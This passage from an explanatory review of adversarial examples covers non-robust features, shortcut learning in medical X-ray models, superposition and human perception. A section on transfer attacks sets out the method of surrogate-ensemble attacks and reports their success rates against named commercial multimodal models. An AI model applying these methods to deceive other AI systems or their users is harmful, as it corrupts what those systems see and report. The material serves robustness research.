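They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. For each photograph, they took an unrelated one and altered it until this network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They then gave the altered picture the first photograph's label. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the guide, the resulting network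 had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the difference came from the data.

### Objections and a counterexample

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published a set of replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the set with randomly picked classes, where a perturbation towards "frog" might add a very faint picture of an actual frog, which is a robust feature at low strength. Goh trained a linear classifier on that set using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images. This is well above chance, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the score with a total of 88%, which is the restricted ImageNet figure.) On the set with fixed class changes, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so this objection does not undermine the more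 telling result from that set.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, unaltered and labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the first network's labels pass on what it has learned. A network that calls a horse on grass a frog has probably associated green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn that association from the mistake.

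Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that passing on useful features is what they had claimed. If the first network's errors came from useless quirks, a second network would learn only those quirks and fail on normal photographs.

The most informative reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), constructed adversarial examples without useful features. Ordinary PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "frog" in any way that works, including ways that would push every network towards that label. Nakkiran added a second term to each step that kept ten other networks' confidence in "dog" high, so the perturbation had to exploit something peculiar to the target network. It still succeeded 98.6% of the time with a budget of 8/255, but hardly ever misled other networks.

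Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every class one place along the list. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples gave the true class for 23.7% of unaltered test photographs and the next class along for 40.4%. For a second network, trained on the new kind, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%. This second network had learned what the pictures visibly showed, but under the wrong names. The result also counts against distillation as a full explanation, because the new examples' labels matched the original network's answers too, yet the second network didn't recover the original's abilities.

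The same reply includes a toy problem with no non-robust features, in which a network must tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a sensible classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training squares the wrong label and trained a network on the full set. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training squares, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test square, so memorising the errors made it vulnerable.

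Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. Adversarial examples can come from faults in a particular network, such as overfitting, and also from useful but non-robust features in the data. Fixing the faults would not remove the second kind, because even a perfectly fitted network would gain accuracy by using those features.

### Whether these features are "real"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful these features are outside classification. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make one set of images with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: ordinary training with labels, and three methods without labels, in which networks matched altered copies of the same picture, filled in hidden patches, or removed added noise. They then put a linear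 classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when networks learned from labels but 0.074 when they learned by matching altered copies of images. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

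Part of this outcome follows from the design of the test. Each picture in the non-robust set looks like an unrelated photograph, with a faint pattern on top that fits the label. Without labels, nothing in training singles out that pattern from the rest of the picture. The experiment does show that non-robust features contain little general information about a scene. But the 2019 claim was that they predict labels, which is all a classifier is trained to do.

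In a second result, which is harder to answer, Li and colleagues found that networks trained on the "robust" images kept little robustness against AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. In one comparison with labels, robust accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. For the worst of the four training methods, robust accuracy was 0.23% or 1.16%, depending on which network had guided the creation of the images. Changing the data can shift robustness, but nobody has produced a strongly robust network this way.

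Perturbations may also contain features that people can recognise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 270 networks with each of 200 photographs, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Recognisable outlines appeared, such as the shape of a shark. People who saw only an averaged perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, against 5% for guessing. The outlines were mostly negatives of the original object, so adding them lowered its contrast. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one network, including the kind of quirk that Nakkiran isolated, so these results describe only the part of perturbations that networks share.

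### Texture before shape

Networks also learn unintended patterns that people can see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat was "Indian elephant". Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

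The bias makes sense because networks trained on ImageNet can do well on it using texture alone. A network that combined evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the shapes roughly intact but made texture useless for classification. When they trained and tested the patch network on the repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%.

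ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test, so the network's design hadn't prevented it from using shape. It was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, though not under blur. But nobody had optimised those distortions against the network, and a preference for shape doesn't by itself protect against a computed perturbation.

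### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A medical imaging model can get an excellent test score while relying on a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

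A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did, so knowing where an X-ray came from is enough to make a good guess.

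About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If images are ranked by source alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH, a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time both images come from the same place, and these ties count as half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

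A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out wouldn't have solved the problem. On average, 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

To test whether the pneumonia model used this information, the group drew new training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two sources.

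| Share with pneumonia (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the source became a better clue, the score rose on data from the training sources and fell on data from Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73), but the pattern is consistent.

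During the pandemic, developers repeated the mistake in a more extreme form. Many trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models, which lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19, as did moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection.

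Testing at another hospital reveals some of these shortcuts but not all. DeGrave and colleagues point out that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on it would have kept part of its score in the new hospitals. Careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

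These shortcuts differ from the non-robust features defined earlier, though standard accuracy tests miss both. A metal marker is large and easy to see, and changing pixels by a few brightness levels won't remove it. It stops predicting the disease when the model is used at another hospital, whereas a non-robust feature keeps working on new images from the same source until someone attacks it.

### More concepts than dimensions

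Another explanation, which two groups tested in 2025 and 2026, concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think a layer represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with d units can fit only d directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to store more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because any one image contains few of the concepts, so they rarely interfere with each other.

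Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading that a network gets for concept j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here aⱼ is how strongly the concept is present and vⱼ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other concepts. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, because vⱼ · vᵢ is then zero.

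Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two dimensions. It gives "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "truck" (−0.6, −0.8), and its answer is the concept with the highest reading. An image containing only a cat at strength 1 produces readings of 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.6 for truck, so the network answers correctly. It also identifies dogs and trucks correctly when they appear alone, but errors can arise when several concepts are present at once.

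| Image | Strengths: cat, dog, truck | Readings: cat, dog, truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.47, −0.64 | dog |
| Only truck changed, by 0.20 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.31, −0.44 | cat |
| All three changed, by 0.02 each | 0.52, 0.53, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.43, −0.62 | cat |

Dog is the strongest concept in every row, and a network with three dimensions could have read the strengths directly and output "dog" each time. In the second row, the cat and dog strengths are unchanged, but the added bit of truck lowers the dog reading more than the cat reading because the truck direction points more strongly away from dog than from cat. In the third row, a change one tenth as large has the same effect because it pushes all three concepts in the most harmful directions.

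The arrangement of the directions matters as much as the crowding. If the three directions were evenly spaced, 120° apart, a truck would lower the cat and dog readings equally and could never change which was higher. With four or more concepts in two dimensions, no arrangement puts every pair the same angle apart.

Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in a linear network of this kind, the best way to turn source class s into target class t is to change each concept i in proportion to vᵢ · (vₜ − vₛ). For turning dog into cat in the example, this gives +1 for cat, −1 for dog and +0.2 for truck. They then trained small networks to identify the strongest of several classes through a narrow layer, attacked them with PGD, and compared the perturbations with the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes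 in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to attack and whether the reverse is also true. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and reconstruct them, varying how often each concept was present. Rarer concepts led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. But vulnerability dipped where networks stored concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again suggests that the arrangement matters. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

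### How far this reaches in image classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The rebuilding error was smaller for more robust versions, which they interpreted as less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and a change other than reduced superposition might make its activations easier to rebuild. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many overlapping concepts, but FGSM raised it only to 128.

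Stevinson and colleagues controlled the crowding more directly by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicts how an attack shifts the scores of classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer and 0.16 with 10 dimensions, one for each class. Some of the agreement at 2 dimensions is unavoidable, since the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers. A 2-dimensional layer is also far from normal practice, and its clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% at 10 dimensions.

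A further test used weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, instead of a narrow layer. Strong weight decay can make a network use few of the dimensions it has. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This makes it plausible that interference matters in some networks people actually train. At the weakest penalty, though, attacks still succeeded while the overlap predicted little about them, so something else must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis say they can't estimate how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks without a way to change it directly in those networks.

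## Why an input made for one model misleads others

An adversarial example computed on one network often misleads another network that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transfer. Because of it, keeping a model's parameters secret does not reliably protect the model. Transfer success rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the attack and on what the two models have in common.

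### From surrogate to target

The three-input model from the earlier examples can serve as a surrogate. Its weights are 2, −3 and 1, and moving each input by 0.05 in the worst direction lowers its score by 0.3. Suppose the secret target has weights 1, −2 and −1. The same perturbation lowers the target's score by

0.05 × (1 + 2 − 1) = 0.1

An attacker who could see the target's weights would lower the third input by 0.2. The two models respond the same way to changes in the first two inputs but in opposite ways to changes in the third, so the change to the third input made without seeing those weights works against the attacker.

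A second surrogate can fix this. If its weights are 2, −1 and −3, the average of the two surrogates is 2, −2 and −1, which has the same signs as the target. A perturbation computed on the average lowers the target's score by the full 0.2, but it lowers the original surrogate's score by only 0.2 instead of 0.3. Averaging makes the perturbation less effective on individual surrogates but favors directions that several models share.

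Recent attacks do this with image encoders such as CLIP, a family of openly available models trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a vector, and pictures and captions that belong together get similar vectors. The attacker picks a source picture, perhaps a butterfly, and a target picture, perhaps a person in bed with cats. The search then looks for a perturbation that moves the butterfly's vector towards the other picture's vector in every surrogate at once. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write this as

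minimise Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where fₘ is surrogate number m and Dₘ measures how far apart its two outputs are. The search works much as PGD does.

At each step the attacker can also cut random crops from the altered picture, enlarge them and average over the results. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in one exact place does badly on the crops, so the search tends to produce patterns that still work when the picture is resized or processed differently. The attacker then submits the finished picture to the target.

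Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured how much the averaging contributes. With three CLIP surrogates and ten crops per step, their attack succeeded on 81.4% of pictures, averaged over six commercial models. With three crops instead of ten, it succeeded on 71.7%. With only one or two surrogates, it succeeded on between 60.0% and 74.9%. They also switched off random parts of each surrogate during the search, which has an effect similar to adding more surrogates. Without that step, success fell to 71.2%.

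### Why secrecy is weak protection

This procedure doesn't require the target's parameters or its answers. Limits on requests and checks for near-identical images can hinder HopSkipJump, but they don't hinder this procedure because the attacker sends no trial queries. Nie and colleagues needed about 245 seconds per picture on a single graphics card.

Keeping a model secret does make each attempt less reliable. An attacker with full access to an undefended network succeeds almost every time, while one who relies on transfer can't tell in advance which pictures will work. The lower reliability matters little to an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each picture had an independent 30% chance of working, ten pictures would give a 97% chance that at least one worked.

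### What two models need to share

In the three-input example, transfer depended on whether the weights had the same signs. For deep networks, the corresponding quantity is the gradient of the loss. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cites earlier work finding that adversarial examples are more likely to transfer when the models' loss gradients point in similar directions. The paper measures how similar the directions are with the average cosine similarity.

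An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's weights only partly agree with the target's. In the earlier example of a linear score with 150,528 inputs, a white-box attack shifted the score by 23.6, and flipping the label took a shift of 10. If the surrogate's weights had the same sign as the target's for only 72% of the inputs, the shift would be 23.6 × (0.72 − 0.28), or about 10.4, which is still enough to flip the label.

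Networks trained on similar data could have similar gradients because they learn the same non-robust features, or because superposition arranges their concepts in similar ways. But Nakkiran's specially constructed examples showed that this similarity isn't guaranteed.

Adversarial examples transfer more easily between models with closely related designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer from DenseNet121 to its larger relative DenseNet201, and between other pairs from the same family. It also finds that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones, apparently because they respond to more general features of a picture. Publishing an adversarially trained model may therefore give attackers a better tool against other people's models.

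### Same answers, different internals

Two networks can give the same answers while storing information in different ways. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this to separate attacks that transfer from attacks that don't. Their first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns the input into H internal numbers and w is the final layer's list of weights. Their second network mixes up the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and undoes the mixing in its final layer:

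f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = f(x)

The two networks agree on every input, but they react differently to the two kinds of attack:

- **A change to the input** has exactly the same effect on both, since f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ).
- **A change δ to the internal numbers** shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

Suppose the first network stores two internal numbers and outputs the first. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Lowering the first stored number by 0.5 in each network lowers the first network's output by 0.5 but doesn't change the second network's output. If Q is a random rotation, the best internal attack on the first network is as likely to move the second network's output in the intended direction as in the opposite one. The average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH))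 times the effect on the first, or 3.5% when H is 512.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would give 20 images from one class the label of another. When they added it to the pixels, it worked about as well on new networks as on those used in the search, or slightly less well. When they added it to an internal layer, it worked on the original networks but did much worse on new ones. Perturbations to the earliest layer they tried transferred best, possibly because the networks' internals had diverged least there.

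An outside attacker usually can't change the values inside someone else's model, so the internal attacks are useful mainly for explaining why attacks on pixels transfer. They suggest that a pixel attack can transfer when two models respond to pictures in similar ways, even if their internals are very different. The proof covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks don't. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

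Adding more surrogates didn't seem to improve transfer in this experiment, but it did in Nie and colleagues' tests. This is probably because ten copies of one design have few individual differences to average out, while CLIP models and commercial systems differ much more.

Many multimodal models pass a picture through an image encoder and an adapter before it reaches the language model. Gupta and colleagues also argued that pictures therefore act like changes to such a model's internals, so attacks using pictures should transfer poorly unless the models' internals are aligned. This claim is harder to reconcile with later results, in which attacks that cause mistaken recognition transfer well, although Gupta and colleagues' evidence came from attacks with a different aim. Alignment may partly explain this transfer. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP models with two open multimodal models, measuring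 whether pairs of layers treated the same pictures as similar. The later layers were often alike, and some layers before the last matched better than the last layers did. Their attack therefore uses a range of late layers to guide its search, but changes only the pixels.

### Why transfer fails

An adversarial input often fails to mislead other models because it fits the surrogate, the model used to make it, too closely. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on models that match photographs with captions. The attack changes a caption, then the photograph, and then the caption again. Removing the last stage weakened the attack on the surrogate but raised its success on a separate CLIP model from 32.4% to 35.7% in finding the caption for a photograph.

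The surrogate and target may also rely on different parts of a picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) show attention maps from ten image encoders that focus on noticeably different regions of the same picture. A perturbation concentrated on the regions the surrogate relies on can miss those the target relies on. They covered parts of each picture, recorded how an open multimodal model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that mattered most. In the best case, the resulting pictures succeeded 93% of the time on a commercial model that the attacker had never queried. When the attacker could query the target itself to find those parts, the best result was 97%.

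Theory can't yet predict whether a given attack will transfer. Jia and colleagues proved that matching corresponding parts of two pictures helps against the target, but they assumed that the gradients for those parts agree across models. Nie and colleagues proved a guarantee that assumes the target behaves roughly like some weighted mixture of the surrogates. Neither attackers nor researchers can check these assumptions without access to the target, so the best evidence comes from trying the attacks.

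### Results on commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested ten commercial multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. They used 1,000 source pictures, 1,000 target pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 tests. Each model described both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model rated how similar the two descriptions were in meaning, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

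The table shows success rates in per cent. M-Attack is an earlier method that uses the same three surrogates, M-Attack-V2 is its successor and uses four, and O-Attack is the new method.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
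| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 65.5 | 77.1 |

The gain over M-Attack is large, but M-Attack-V2 is the fairer comparison, and it was only 11.6 points behind on average. Several of the models are cheaper, faster versions, so their results may not hold for the larger models sold under the same names. The paper calls the Grok model 4.3 in its results but 4.1 Fast in its list of versions.

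Success depended heavily on the budget. Averaged over six of the models, it was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

The 0.5 threshold is fairly lenient. Under the scoring instructions, two descriptions can score between 0.5 and 0.7 if they share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. When the source was a motorboat and the target a flock of sheep, several models described sheep inside a red vehicle. Some called the picture surreal or edited, which might alert a person reading the answer. Success rates fell as the threshold rose, approaching zero for many models at the strictest settings. But chance matches can't explain the main result, because one older attack scored only 0.6% on average under the same rules.

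In a test that scored answers to questions about pictures against known correct answers, average accuracy across six commercial models fell from 60.7% on the original pictures to 16.1% on the altered ones. An altered picture can stop a model from answering correctly about the real scene, even if it doesn't make the model produce a clean description of the target scene.

More reasoning didn't reliably help models resist the attack. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of pictures with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. The six-point rise is too small to show that reasoning makes models more vulnerable in general. But if the image encoder has already represented a butterfly as something close to a bedroom with cats, further reasoning starts from the wrong evidence.

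### Whether newer models resist better

In July 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that their attack worked less well on two small GPT-5 models than on two small GPT-4.1 models. The researchers altered photographs by at most 2/255, replaced one word in each caption, and asked the models whether the photograph and caption matched. They counted an answer of "mismatch" as a success for the attack.

| Model | Attack success |
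|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |

The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from 1,000 pairs, and those for the smaller models from 5,000. The results don't show steady progress, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. They also don't isolate visual errors, because if the attack changes "dog" to "horse" in a caption, "mismatch" is the right answer. In a related test on a CLIP model, changing only a word succeeded 29.2% of the time and changing only the photograph 8.3%, so much of the effect probably comes from the text. A model with a low score in the table might recognize images better, or it might just accept captions with a wrong word more often.

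Jia and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, changing only the pictures. Their attack, which used five surrogates and a budget of 16/255, succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier method they tried averaged 21.5 points lower. Nie and colleagues reported a higher rate, 77.1%, but their attack and surrogates differed as well as their targets, so the gap doesn't show that the newer models are harder to fool.

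## How people judge the same images

Researchers who design attacks usually assume that a person would still give the original answer, because the perturbations are kept small and the images look unchanged. Other researchers have tested this assumption, mostly by treating people as another black-box target and measuring whether perturbations made on networks transfer to them.

### A fifteenth of a second

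Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the test as favourable to the attack as they could in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each perturbation on ten image networks at once, and added a layer in front of the networks to blur the outer parts of a picture roughly as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 levels, enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons to classify it, for example as "cat" or "dog".

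Some pictures were clean, and some carried a perturbation towards the other class. A third group carried the same kind of perturbation flipped upside down, so it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. In a fourth group, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog".

Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on those with the upside-down perturbation. Most people who judged spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage, also did worse on attacked pictures. When neither button was right, people chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time. This is the best evidence in the study, because a perturbation that only spoiled the picture wouldn't favour one wrong answer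 over the other.

The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data. Attacked pictures raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. Two networks that were not used to make the perturbations scored 6% to 17% on the attacked pictures, but 85% to 95% on the upside-down versions.

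Elsayed and colleagues argued that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, so the perturbations had misled hurried viewers without changing what the picture showed. That is mostly right, but when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, people still made more errors on attacked pictures (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%). The team concedes that perturbations this strong may partly hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

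### Which picture is more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both the strong perturbations and the short viewing time by asking people to compare two versions of one photograph. The photograph might show a vase of flowers, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could look at both for as long as they wanted before saying which was more like a cat. Someone insensitive to the perturbations would pick each version half the time.

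The group ran three experiments of this kind, with 389, 396 and 389 participants and perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In the first, one version was perturbed to be more like its true class and the other less. In the second, the control was the same perturbation flipped left to right. In the third, the two versions were perturbed toward different wrong classes, as with the vase. People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. If 100 people each compared one pair, about 56 would pick the "cat" version, compared with 50 by chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every class the group tested.

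In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that the bias was reliable even at 2 levels out of 255, and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They add that people still clearly see the vase that the network no longer identifies.

These experiments show that human vision picks up some of the information in a perturbation, but not that the perturbation makes people misjudge an image. Neither version of the vase is a cat, so no answer was wrong. The 2018 study did measure errors, but only with perturbations of 32 levels.

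### Images that mean nothing to people

Some images that mislead networks contain no object. A search algorithm can produce a pattern of stripes or static that a network confidently labels "penguin". These "fooling images" don't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, because they have no original object for a person to identify, but researchers can use them to test whether people and networks respond to the same patterns.

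Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can tell how a machine will label such images. In one of their experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and 88% of participants agreed with the network at above-chance rates. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this figure is a poor measure of how much people agreed with the network. A participant counted as above chance after matching the network on just 2 of the 48 images, and so did half of those with a single match. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and some of it came from images that looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence.

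How often people agreed with the network also depended on which other labels they were offered. The network labelled one image with a glowing orange curve "volcano". In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all fit an orange curve. Across ten images with competing labels, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they picked it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have ruled out labels that didn't fit the colour or outline and guessed among the rest. The experimenters made the test hard by choosing tempting alternatives by eye, but the network gave its label with over 99% confidence when it had 1,000 to choose from.

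Dujmović and colleagues then made images resembling television static that two networks classified confidently. Overall, people matched these images to the intended class no better than chance, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. At least some of the patterns that networks rely on are therefore meaningless to people, even with unlimited time to look.

### Perturbations made on robust networks

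The perturbations that barely affected people all came from networks with ordinary or mostly ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network instead. They used PGD on several versions of ResNet-50 and showed 119 people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each. People chose among nine animal categories, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

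Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30, made on a network trained to withstand ℓ2 attacks of size 3, led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size made on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

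Whether a budget of 30 counts as small is debatable. Each picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so a change of that length, spread evenly, moves every value by about 20 brightness levels. That is more than the largest change in the vase experiments. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random noise of that size leaves people's answers unchanged, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They also tried blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget. This didn't make people choose that animal more often, so the direction of the change mattered a great deal, as it does for networks.

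The result fits the account of non-robust features. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on them, so the smallest change that still turns "dog" into "bird" is one that adds something bird-like to the image. People were still harder to mislead. It typically took about twice the perturbation to disrupt their judgments as much as those of a similar robust network.

### When the original label no longer fits

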